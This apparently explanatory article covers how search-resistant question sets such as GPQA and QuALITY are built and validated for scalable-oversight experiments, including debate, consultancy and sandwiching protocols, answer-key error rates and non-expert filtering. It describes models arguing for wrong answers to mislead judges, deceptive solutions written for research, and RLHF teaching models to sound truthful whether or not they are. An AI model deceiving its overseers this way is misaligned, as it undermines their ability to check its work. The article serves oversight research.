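# Building question sets that experts can answer and skilled non-experts with web access cannot

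## What is a search-resistant question set, and why does oversight research want one?

A search-resistant question set is a set of exam-style questions that specialists answer correctly and that capable people from other fields get wrong, even with plenty of time and a search engine. Each question comes with an answer key, the answer that the set counts as correct. The best-known example is *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), which has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Most people know GPQA as a test for AI models, but Rein and colleagues also wanted it for experiments in which people have to judge answers they cannot check alone.

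That position is becoming common. Someone who asks a language model for a long derivation, or for an audit of a complicated schedule, may get back an argument they could not have written. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that reading the argument does not settle whether to believe it. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, since the explanation need not match how the model reached its answer. Some claims allow a quick spot check. A conference organizer can pick a few speakers and rooms at random and compare the schedule with the records, but a historian who wants to know which product a chemical reaction yields has no obvious equivalent.

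The same difficulty arises when companies train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what the raters prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Scalable oversight means methods that let people, or weaker models, judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, instead use the term for the problem of supervising such systems, while Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use it for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The field is still mostly experimental.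 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

Most of the experiments use one of two protocols. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for rival answers before a judge, the person or weaker model who decides which answer to accept. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge may question the model. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, so the judge could learn nothing from which answer it defended. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF. Zhang and colleagues observe that an ordinary session with an AI assistant has the same structure, though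 the assistant picks its own answer.

An experiment to test whether either protocol works needs a judge who fails without help, a trustworthy answer key, and a model that might help or mislead the judge. A judge who already knows the answer will score well under any protocol, even a useless one. If the key is wrong, a judge can lose points for seeing through a bad argument. Michael and colleagues had this problem even with reading-comprehension questions. Their debaters, who had read the source text, rated the key a toss-up 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong another 3%, which put the best score a judge could hope for at about 92.5%. The model must sometimes be wrong, or the judge could simply agree with it, but it must also have some relevant knowledge for the judge to draw out.

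These needs conflict. Questions so hard that a capable non-expert can't answer them are often ones that experts get wrong too, so making questions harder for the judge usually makes the answer key less certain.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a design that supplies all three. Cotra started from GPT-3, a language model that had absorbed a lot of medical text and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default it didn't, because it imitated whatever sort of internet user the prompt suggested. Cotra proposed picking a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for ways the less capable group could use the model to reproduce the experts' judgments. For example, people who cannot code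 might try to match software engineers, or people who speak one language and have a dictionary might try to match bilinguals. In this design, called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts then check the result.

Experts must stay out of the exercise until the end. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed a reader's condition that no expert data enter the training process, since the exercise is a rehearsal for overseeing models that no expert can check. Another commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that business owners who know no law have drafted contracts for centuries with lawyers who don't know what the owners want, and that an owner who is also a legal expert still gets a better contract. In that comparison, the overseer may also be unable to say what he wants. Exam questions leave out this difficulty, because a question with a fixed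 key tests only whether the overseer accepts the right answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies this problem with users who lack software expertise and must steer a model that writes product specifications.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first experiment on Cotra's plan. They simplified it by letting participants talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of live experts. The two tasks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, a reading test in which participants had five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words. Five contractors worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and a separate 100 without it. On MMLU, participants averaged 57.2% alone, the model scored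 65.6% at its best setting, and participants with the model scored 75.4%. The corresponding figures for QuALITY were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%.

People and model together therefore did better than either alone, though the samples were too small for the exact margins to mean much. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would get. They also excluded one participant per task from the analysis for doing too well unaided, with scores of 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. This was reasonable, because the experiment needed participants who couldn't do the tasks well alone, but it shows how easily participants can fail to meet that requirement. The rules also forbade web search in the unaided condition, though a real overseer could use it. Some of the model's contribution on MMLU may have been no more than a search engine would have supplied,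 and the experiment had no condition that could separate the two.

The simple chat protocol also left people confident in some wrong answers. When their combined vote on MMLU reached the highest confidence level, it was right 81% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports later human studies meant to strengthen this baseline. One presented participants with opposing arguments, and another had a model guide their own research. Experts judged many of the model's research guidelines unhelpful, so the second study lacked a model that could help.

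### Ignorance by time limit and by hidden text

The easiest way to get a judge who fails at a task is to handicap someone who could do it. A reader of Cotra's post suggested giving people too little time or withholding relevant facts from them.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built a question set, *QuALITY*, that suited the purpose well. They hired writers to read English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and write four-option questions about them. One set of annotators read the whole text without a time limit, to confirm that each question had a single right answer. Another set had 45 seconds, enough to skim or to search for a keyword. A question entered the "hard" subset if most of the timed annotators got it wrong and the untimed ones supported its answer key. This subset came to 3,360 of 6,737 questions. New annotators with unlimited time later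 agreed with the key, by majority vote, on 93.5% of a sample from the full set. The design is useful to experimenters because a time limit is enough to keep people from knowing the answers, and anyone willing to read for half an hour can check the key.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the passage and written arguments for two answers. They acknowledged that the time limit made the task more artificial than they wanted. Michael and colleagues hid the passage entirely, so their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software certified as verbatim. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge didn't help either. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer.

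Such a judge, however, lacks only access to a text he could understand, so a debater may settle the question by quoting the decisive line. A judge who lacks expertise can have the relevant textbook open at the right page and still not see which of two derivations breaks a rule, and a certified quotation does not solve that problem. A lack of expertise also allows a kind of deception that a hidden story does not test well, in which the judge has every fact and the error lies in how the argument combines them.

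The researchers who used hidden texts and time limits knew this. Parrish and colleagues distinguished dense technical writing, which demands expert knowledge, from writing that is merely long, and chose the long kind as a case study. Michael and colleagues said their set-up addressed "a limited notion of expertise gap". In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that future systems will probably differ from people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge as well as in what they have read, so the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from differences in ability. They used weaker models as judges and ran GPQA questions in two forms, one with an explanatory article that only the debaters could read and one with no article. Debate's advantage over a judge answering alone was clearest in tasks with a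 hidden text.

Researchers can also create a knowledge gap by choosing subjects the judges don't know. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited judges without expertise in ten scientific and technological topics and gave the debaters no privileged text. This is closer to the real situation, but the gap lasts only while the judges stay off the web, because some of the disputed facts, such as whether supersonic airliners ever carried passengers, can be looked up in seconds.

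Search resistance is meant to remove that weakness. If a skilled person with web access and enough time has still failed, an experimenter can let the judge use a browser and attribute more of any improvement to the protocol. *Safetywashing* (2024) names GPQA and QuALITY as the two datasets in common use for scalable oversight experiments, and they represent the two ways of making a judge ignorant. Experiments with QuALITY withhold the text or the time to read it, while those with GPQA rely on the judge lacking the necessary knowledge and skill.

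### Hard for models, hard for non-experts

When an AI company calls a question set hard, it usually means that models do badly on it, but oversight research needs sets on which non-experts do badly. A set can have either property without the other, though people often treat them as the same.

ARC-AGI-3 is a clear example of a benchmark that was hard for models but unsuitable for oversight experiments. Chollet (2026) describes it as a series of abstract, turn-based environments, something like small video games without instructions, in which the player must work out the goal by exploring. It deliberately avoids language and specialist knowledge. When it was released in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the organization behind it, reported that humans scored 100% and the best AI systems 0.26%. This made it an excellent measure of what models lacked, but it would have been useless for an oversight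 experiment because people needed no help and the models could offer none. It also did not stay as difficult for models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of a later model, found that on levels it completed, the model could execute a solution in fewer actions than the human baseline.

GPQA blurred the distinction between questions that are hard for skilled non-experts and questions that are hard for models, because in 2023 its questions were hard for both. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34%, where guessing gives 25%, and the strongest system built on GPT-4 scored 39%. Models have since overtaken the specialists who checked the questions, but a biologist who failed a physics item in 2023 would presumably still fail it today without an AI to consult.

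The two properties also come from different ways of selecting questions. A non-expert-failure filter keeps a question only if most non-expert validators, skilled people from other fields who try it with web access, get it wrong, while a model-failure filter keeps it only if current AI models get it wrong. Pang and colleagues faced a similar choice when they built QuALITY. They told their writers to aim for questions that other people would find difficult, because models of the time did so poorly on the texts that their failures would have given the writers little guidance, and because selecting against particular models risked making the set a worse test for others.

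When models master a question set, it becomes less useful for some experiments than for others. Bowman and colleagues' design needs a model that still makes mistakes, because otherwise the person cannot improve on its answers. Debate and assigned-side consultancy don't need the model to make mistakes, because the experimenter tells a model to defend the wrong answer. A model that knows the subject thoroughly may make these tests more realistic, provided the judge still doesn't know it well.

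## How was GPQA built, and how sure are its answers?

To build GPQA, Rein and colleagues paid specialists to write questions and then paid other people to try to answer them. David Rein, the first author, described the work in *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, an essay on a New York University website, after people on Twitter found an error in one question and began to doubt the rest. He wrote that the set almost certainly contained many more mistakes but was still useful.

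Six people handled each question. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote it, with four answer options, an answer key and an explanation. Another specialist in the same field, called an expert validator, then answered the question and commented on it, and the writer could revise it once. A second expert validator answered next. Three non-expert validators also tried the question, with unrestricted access to the web.

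The writer could revise a question only once, after the first expert validated it and before the second did. Any fault that only the second validator noticed therefore stayed in. If the writer changed the question, the two validators answered different versions of it.

Pang and colleagues had organized feedback differently for QuALITY. Their 22 writers worked in rounds of 6 to 30 passages and received detailed feedback based on the validators' results, which they could use to write better questions in the next round. They also earned bonuses based on how many of their questions qualified for the hard subset, which required questions to be answerable as well as difficult. A bonus for difficulty alone would have rewarded ambiguous questions, which are hard for everyone to answer correctly.

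Non-experts who answered GPQA questions correctly received bonuses, which Rein calls large without giving amounts. The bonuses gave non-experts a reason to keep searching, so a wrong answer was less likely to mean that someone had stopped trying, although each question got only three attempts.

### What the checking cost

Rein puts the cost of GPQA at about $120,000, not counting his own salary, with average pay of almost $100 an hour. He breaks down the time for one question roughly as 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts:

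30 + (2 × 15) + (3 × 20) = 120 minutes

Two hours of work per question at $100 an hour comes to $200, so $120,000 would pay for about 600 questions. Half of that time goes to the non-experts, whom the experimenters expect to fail. In practice the non-experts took even longer, over 35 minutes each on average, which Rein attributes to the bonuses and to their interest in the problems. Pang and colleagues' writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, earned an average of $21.05 an hour, compared with the $100 assumed here.

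Experts who spent longer on each question would presumably catch more mistakes, but Rein estimates that this could push the cost to high six or even seven figures. On a fixed budget, more checking also means fewer questions. Money doesn't entirely solve recruitment either, because the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. A project like GPQA therefore depends on finding specialists who want to help test AI.

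### Three sets, one inside another

GPQA comes in three versions. The extended set contains every question that Rein and colleagues collected. The main set contains the 448 questions that passed a first, looser filter, and people usually mean this version when they give GPQA's size. The Diamond set, with 198 questions, is the strictest version and the one that AI developers mostly use to test models.

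A question had to meet two conditions to enter Diamond. According to Rein, either both expert validators had to choose the answer marked correct, or one had to choose it and the other had to have made a clear, demonstrable mistake. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses Diamond as test material, reports that most non-experts had to answer incorrectly. Each question had three non-experts, so at least two had to be wrong.

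*Sanity Checks* and many people call Diamond the hardest subset of GPQA, which is only partly right. The condition on non-experts favours harder questions, but the condition on experts removes questions that defeated specialists, along with questions that have bad answer keys. Both conditions also depend on the validators' own answers, so those validators' scores on Diamond make experts look better, and non-experts worse, than they were.

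For the extended set, which predates this selection, Rein reports that expert validators answered 65% of questions correctly and non-experts 34%. With a gap of 31 points, an oversight experiment would show a large effect if a model's help brought a judge with a non-expert's knowledge up to the experts' level. GPT-4 scored 39%, which is between the two groups, as sandwiching requires, but only five points above the non-experts, so in 2023 there was little reason to expect much help from it.

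### How 65% becomes 74%

Expert agreement is the share of items on which expert validators reach the answer key. (An item is one question together with its key and any written solution.) If specialists miss a third of the questions in their own field, this measure doesn't show how many of the misses come from flawed items and how many from the validators. An item is flawed if its key is wrong or its question is ambiguous or unsolvable as written. But a validator may also make a mistake or lack knowledge that the writer has. Rein points out that even experts in the same subfield can know different things.

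To separate these causes, Rein and colleagues read all the expert validators' responses. In a quarter of the cases where the validator and the key disagreed, the validator had explicitly acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

65% + (0.25 × 35%) = 73.75%,

or about 74%. *Sanity Checks* describes this figure as the experts' score after discounting questions that they had identified as flawed. The adjustment actually concerns experts who conceded that the question was sound and that they had got it wrong.

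Rein treats the remaining 26% as an upper bound on the share of questions likely to be flawed. Some of that 26% must be validators' own mistakes that they never noticed. But validators see the writer's answer before they concede a mistake, and one who was right the first time could easily give way to a confident colleague on a hard problem. Such a concession would raise the 74% and, if the other validator had chosen the writer's answer, could also let a flawed question into Diamond.

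### What expert agreement proves

When a specialist works through a question and picks the answer marked correct from four options, that is evidence that a trained reader would reach it. It makes a typing error in the answer key unlikely, for example. A second specialist who picks the same answer adds to the evidence, but how much depends on how specialists respond when the marked answer is wrong.

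In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, 200 are flawed, and an item is kept only if two experts' answers both match its key. If each expert answers a sound item correctly 80% of the time, 0.8 × 0.8 × 800 = 512 of the sound items are kept. If each expert matches a flawed key 10% of the time, independently of the other, 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = 2 of the flawed items are kept. The two checks therefore cut the share of flawed items from 20% to 2 in 514, or about 0.4%.

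Now suppose the rule and the experts' accuracy on sound questions stay the same, but the flaws come from a misconception common in the field, so each expert matches a flawed key half the time. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 200 = 50 flawed items survive, about 9% of the 562 that remain.

In general, if *f* is the share of flawed items, *e* the chance that an expert answers a sound item correctly and *m* the chance that an expert matches a flawed key, then with independent experts

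flawed share of survivors = *f m*² / (*f m*² + (1 − *f*) *e*²).

The table keeps *f* at 20% and *e* at 80% and varies how experts respond to a flawed key. The 25% row is for experts who guess on those items.

| How experts respond to a flawed key | Expert agreement on all items | Flawed share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Each matches it 10% of the time, independently | 66% | 0.4% |
| Each matches it 10% of the time, always on the same items | 66% | 3.8% |
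| Each matches it 25% of the time, independently | 69% | 2.4% |
| Each matches it 50% of the time, independently | 74% | 8.9% |

In the rows with 66% agreement, one set ends up with nearly ten times the other's share of flawed items, so we cannot tell the sets apart by overall agreement. GPQA's agreement is close to theirs, at 65%. Agreement would also be about the same, at 64.5%, in a set where 30% of items were flawed, experts answered 75% of the sound ones correctly, and each expert independently matched a flawed key 40% of the time. About 11% of the surviving items in that set would be flawed.

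These numbers also make Rein's 26% less certain as an upper limit. The limit depends on experts rarely matching a flawed key, because each match counts a flawed item as agreement.

Rein acknowledges this problem. A validator can pick the right option for a different or mistaken reason, so two experts giving the same answer doesn't guarantee that a question is sound. He therefore places the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, with the upper figure assuming that agreement always means a sound question. He guesses that false agreement is rare, but he calls this an intuition and had not measured it. The only way he could think of to measure it was to have writers and validators discuss each question to find out whether they had understood it the same way.

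Agreement on a multiple-choice question also shows only that the keyed answer is the best of the four options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had two annotators look at the Diamond questions with the options removed. Both annotators judged only 126 of the questions specific enough to have a unique answer.

### The Kraus-operator question

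One question in the Twitter discussion shows how experts can agree on an answer to a defective question. It was about Kraus operators, which physicists use to describe how noise changes the state of a quantum system. The writer had referred to the Kraus operators of a state, but they belong to the process that acts on the state, called a quantum channel.

The first validator still endorsed the answer key. The validator liked the question a lot, admitted to a careless mistake, and added that a solver could have found the right option by eliminating those that failed the conditions any valid answer must meet. The second validator noticed the faulty wording, proposed a correction and cited a textbook, but the one round of revision was already over, so the wording stayed.

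The question also had a wrong coefficient in one of the operators. A physicist who contacted Rein after the release said the keyed answer was still recognizably correct. The answer had to depend linearly on the original state and satisfy the completeness condition, which keeps the total probability at one, and those two requirements were enough to identify it.

So the answer key was right, although the question contained two errors. Specialists could easily work out what the writer must have meant, but a non-expert judge in a debate would find this harder. A debater defending a wrong option could point to the misuse of "state", a real error, to discredit the right answer. The judge would have no way of knowing that specialists consider the error harmless.

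### Later checks of Diamond

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had experts go through Diamond again for *FindTheFlaws*, to produce pairs of correct and deceptive solutions for research on oversight. They had GPT-4 rearrange each question writer's explanation into numbered steps, then hired 20 experts, 17 of them with a PhD in a relevant field, to accept, revise or rewrite the result. The experts also worked on a deceptive solution to each question that a non-expert with web access might believe.

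Recchia and colleagues marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of these, an original GPQA validator had already expressed doubt about the answer. Of the other 191 solutions, the new experts revised or rewrote 45 and were confident that 143 had no problems. For the remaining three, they were confident only that the rearrangement had added no new errors, and did not judge whether the solution was correct.

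In the worked example above, a surviving share of 3.5% would mean that experts matched flawed keys about 30% of the time, well above the optimistic 10%. But the seven questions are disputed, and the new expert may be wrong. The check may also have missed flawed questions. The experts started from the writer's own solution and judged whether it held up, which is easier than solving the problem and more likely to end in agreement. A specialist who shared the writer's misconception would not have noticed the error.

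A statistical check that needs no experts gives a similar figure. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analysed the answers of 114 AI models to questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Abler models choose the answer marked correct (the key) more often on a sound question, but tend to choose it less often if it is wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve on which the ablest models always choose the key and another on which they never do, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. Among the 200 most suspicious questions across all the benchmarks, about 95% had wrong keys, according to a strong model that weighed the arguments on each side.

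The method flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis, or 3.6%, compared with 4.6% of all the questions. Only one Diamond question was among the 200 most suspicious. Land and Bikel had the answers of 114 models, but they did not try to decide whether the six answer keys were wrong because they lacked the scientific expertise. They suggest that these may be sound questions with a wrong option plausible enough to attract strong models, which GPQA's writers were supposed to provide.

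The two rates are close, but one measures disputes between specialists and the other measures unusual patterns in models' answers, and they may not involve the same questions. Neither check suggests that a quarter of Diamond is flawed, as Rein's lower limit would allow. A few percent looks more likely, though none of these checks would catch a misconception shared by the writer, the validators, the later experts and the strongest models.

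### Using a set that contains errors

Rein argues that a question set with mistakes is still informative for scores below an accuracy ceiling, which he proposes estimating from expert agreement. Above the ceiling, gains may come from matching errors in the answer key rather than from knowing more. The ceiling for the extended set is about 74%. If a model improves from 40% to 60%, the natural explanation is that it has learned more science, but some of a gain from 80% to 85% probably comes from predicting what question writers get wrong.

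A model can score above the ceiling by finding the intended answers to flawed questions like the Kraus one. Writers' errors are often predictable because they come from common misconceptions or are obvious slips, so a model that can predict them can still find the intended answer. Rein thinks this is a useful skill in its own right, and that scores above the ceiling can still separate models, though they mean something different from scores below it.

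His argument depends on his stated assumption that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the answer keys of the flawed ones. Suppose that 26% of questions are flawed. A model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly and matches 5% of the flawed keys scores 71.6%. A model that answers only 85% of the sound questions correctly but matches 40% of the flawed keys scores 73.3%. Both scores are below the ceiling, yet the model that is worse at the sound questions scores higher. This could happen if the second model had seen the answer key during training or had learned the same misconceptions as the question writers. For models trained in similar ways on similar text, the assumption is reasonable, and differences of ten or twenty points are unlikely to come from flawed questions alone.

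Rein considers Diamond valid for measuring scores above 74% because he expects it to contain few mistakes. If the seven questions that Recchia and colleagues marked are the only bad ones, the ceiling is about 96.5%. The top score on Vals AI's leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), is 95.45%, about two questions below that ceiling.

Rein also thinks that people pay too much attention to error rates and too little to validity, which is whether a test measures what its users care about. Questions scraped from the internet or generated by a model can often get very high expert agreement, but they may be a poor test of whether a model can do difficult science. For example, a list of simple sums would have almost no flawed items, but judges wouldn't need help to check the answers.

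His case is about scoring models, but flawed items do more damage in an oversight experiment. Suppose judges choose between the key and one rival answer, and a debate raises their chance of choosing the true answer from 50% to 80%. If the key is wrong and the rival is true, their agreement with the key falls from 50% to 20%. If 26% of items were flawed in this way, the measured gain would be (0.74 × 30) − (0.26 × 30) = 14.4 points, less than half of the real 30. With 3.5% flawed, it would be 27.9 points. An experimenter who used the extended set could therefore conclude that a good protocol was mediocre.

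## How can human non-experts show that a question resists search?

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* supports the word "Google-proof" with the non-experts' score of 34%. This measure of search resistance depends on the protocol, including who the non-experts are and the conditions they work under. With more time, better pay or a degree in a neighbouring field, they might have found more of the answers.

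Most shortcuts in the protocol make questions look harder than they are. The experimenter records the same wrong answer for a non-expert who gives up after a minute as for one who reads three textbook chapters without understanding them.

### What three attempts can show

A question could enter GPQA's Diamond set only if at most one of its three non-experts answered correctly. If each of them independently has a chance *p* of answering correctly, the question passes with probability

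(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²,

where (1 − *p*)³ is the chance that all three fail and 3*p*(1 − *p*)² the chance that exactly one succeeds. When non-experts can only guess among four options, *p* is 25% and the sum is 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84. The table also gives the results of a stricter rule, under which a single correct answer is enough to reject the question.

| Chance that a non-expert answers correctly | Passes if at most one of three is correct | Passes only if none is correct |
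|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 84% | 42% |
| 60% | 35% | 6% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.1% |

The looser rule removes nearly all the questions that almost anyone can look up, but it keeps a third of those that most people can. The stricter rule removes more of both kinds, but it also rejects 58% of the questions on which people can only guess. Requiring people to write the answer themselves prevents most of these rejections, because lucky guesses are then rare.

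Three attempts give little evidence about any one question. Suppose that non-experts can only guess on half of the candidate questions and solve the other half 60% of the time. Of the questions that pass the looser filter, 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.35) = 71% would be ones on which non-experts can only guess, and the other 29% would be ones that most non-experts could solve. Even three failures out of three are not conclusive, because if 63% of similar people could solve a question, three in a row would still fail it 5% of the time.

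The filter can also make recorded scores much too low. A question that non-experts solve 60% of the time passes the filter only when at least two of its three searchers happen to fail, so the recorded scores on such questions that pass average 27%. New searchers with the same skills would score 60% on them.

The same attempts are much more informative about a whole set, before any filtering. With 500 questions there are 1,500 attempts, enough to estimate an average of 34% to within about 2.4 points if the attempts are independent. The experimenter can also count how often all three searchers succeed. If every question gives each searcher the same 34% chance, all three will be right on about 4% of the questions. If everyone can find the answer to 12% of the questions and has to guess on the rest, the average is still 34%, but all three will be right on about 13%. Publishing these counts along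 with the average would let readers see whether a set contains a block of easy questions.

### Who searches, and for how long

Protocols differ widely, even when one project borrows from another. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected 1,604 questions on subjects including law and biomedicine, each with more than one correct option. They adapted GPQA's instructions for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to get a human score to compare with models' scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests AI systems that search the web on 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. It used people to filter the questions and later to measure how hard the remaining ones were.

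| | GPQA | Xu and colleagues | *LiveBrowseComp* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers | Skilled people from other fields | Mechanical Turk workers | Graduates who had passed a search test |
| Time per question | Over 35 minutes on average | Two-minute minimum | 30 minutes in the filter; later, two hours before giving up |
| Pay | Bonuses for correct answers | $0.84 per question | About $9.60 an hour |
| Purpose | Filter and baseline | Baseline | Filter, then baseline with new people |
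| Baseline score | 34% | 17.9% | 31% |

The scores are not comparable, because guessing gives 25% on GPQA, while a SATA-Bench worker had to mark every correct option and no others.

Members of the public are the easiest non-experts to recruit, but a crowd worker may fail a chemistry question because of vocabulary that wouldn't stop a science graduate. The failure is therefore weak evidence that a graduate would fail too. A biochemist may count as a non-expert on an organic chemistry question and yet know half of what it requires. If crowd workers can only guess and biochemists are right 60% of the time, the question has an 84% chance of passing GPQA's rule when tested on crowd workers and a 35% chance when tested on biochemists.

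LiveBrowseComp selected people for their skill at searching. Candidates needed a degree and experience in data annotation, and each tried ten questions from BrowseComp, an older set of hard web searches. They had to solve at least two and spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, so anyone who solved exactly two spent at least sixteen hours on the other eight. When people who passed this test fail a question, poor search technique is less likely to be the reason.

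A minimum time can apply to every answer or only to giving up. Xu and colleagues asked workers to spend at least two minutes on each question, but discarded answers as rushed only if they took less than one. The legal questions come from a collection of EU documents that average 727 words, which take about three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A worker could therefore meet the minimum before finishing the text or doing any searching. A minimum that applies only to giving up doesn't delay people who find the answer quickly, and it covers the people whose failures count as evidence. They may still use the time poorly, so it helps to have a record of their work. The people who tested LiveBrowseComp's questions for difficulty had to note the pages they visited and the time they took.

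The same project provides some evidence on how much time is enough. Its researchers gave each question to three people and dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. A separate group, with the two-hour minimum, then solved 31% of the remaining questions they tried, close to their 30% on BrowseComp. The first three people may have failed partly through bad luck and not only for lack of time, since three people who each have a 31% chance of solving a question will all fail 33% of the time.

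### Pay, sources and permission to give up

Flat pay per question rewards people for stopping early. SATA-Bench paid $0.84 per question, so a worker who took two minutes earned the equivalent of $25.20 an hour, while one who took twenty minutes earned $2.52 an hour. Hourly pay, as in LiveBrowseComp, removes that incentive but doesn't reward correct answers the way GPQA's bonuses do. Low effort can make a filter much less reliable. If half of the attempts are guesses by people who have stopped trying, a question that diligent searchers solve 90% of the time passes GPQA's rule 39% of the time instead of 3%.

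A non-expert with web access may still fail because the decisive article is behind a paywall, even though a student with a university login could have read it in minutes. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual set of web-search questions, avoids this by accepting only sources that need no payment, login or private membership. Its question writers also submit the exact location of the evidence and the date they consulted it, so a later checker can see whether the source has changed.

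LiveBrowseComp's question writers had to make sure that the answer did not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text or any trivial rewording of it. This check takes little effort and catches questions that people can answer by pasting them into a search engine. It doesn't test whether someone could find the answer by breaking the question into parts and searching for each, so it cannot replace human attempts.

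Xu and colleagues also forbade their workers to consult AI assistants or other people. Under such a ban, a question may count as search-resistant even if anyone with a chatbot could answer it. The ban is also hard to enforce when people work from home. Clifford and Jerit (2016) discuss studies in which people did better on political knowledge questions online than by telephone or on paper, and treat this as evidence that some online respondents look up the answers. Secret use of AI would make questions look easier than they are for someone working without it, an error in the opposite direction from the others.

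SATA-Bench's workers could also answer "I don't know". Someone who has narrowed four options down to two will be right half the time if they have to choose and never if they decline. If all three searchers are in this position, the question's chance of passing GPQA's rule rises from 50% when they must choose to 100% when they all decline. *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (Prior and Lupia, 2008) cites Mondak and Davis's finding that discouraging "don't know" in political surveys increased correct answers by 10–15%. To learn when people are guessing, an experimenter can require an answer and ask separately how sure they are.

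### What published human scores leave out

Readers can allow for these choices only if experimenters report them, and they often don't. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) looked at studies behind prominent claims that AI had outperformed people. Some studies did not report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. One claim about image classification was based on a single human annotator.

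Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found similar gaps in well-known tests of language understanding. Details of the annotators and their instructions were often missing. Pay was sometimes undisclosed, and the highest reported rate was $23.75 an hour. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, and Tedeschi and colleagues think this may partly explain why models beat those workers by so much. This is plausible, but the better-paid workers did different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pay.

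In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models. Most of its criteria for human baselines also apply to tests of search resistance. At a minimum, a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it should also describe recruitment, incentives, the time participants actually spent and any signs of poor motivation. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if a study fails to get people's best work, the human baseline will be artificially low and the model will seem more dangerous than it is. In a search-resistant set, the same failure makes the questions seem harder than they are.

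By this standard, SATA-Bench describes its human test incompletely. It gives the pay, the rules and the minimum time, but not the workers' education or how long they usually took. LiveBrowseComp does report the distribution of search times, separately for solved and unsolved questions.

Even when a human score exists, it may come from a different version of the test than the one the model took. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three companies' reports from spring 2025, before the standard came out. All three had used versions of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the human score that the other two included. The human score that Reed and colleagues added for comparison came from a harder version, in which people had to identify every correct option, while Gemini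 had to pick only one.

### Telling lack of effort from inability

Psychologists distinguish how people do on a task (performance) from what they are able to do (competence). *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that the way researchers administer a task can create a gap between the two. For a search-resistant set, we need to know how often non-experts would still fail if they tried hard.

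Prior and Lupia tested the effect of effort directly. Shortly before the 2004 US presidential election, they asked 14 questions about politics to more than 1,200 Americans, randomly divided into four groups. Some people had one minute per question and others had 24 hours for the whole set. Half of the people under each time limit earned $1 per correct answer, and the rest earned nothing. According to Good Authority, a political science site, people with one minute and no reward averaged 4.5 correct answers. The reward alone raised the average to 5.0, extra time alone raised it to 5.4, and both together raised it to 5.6.

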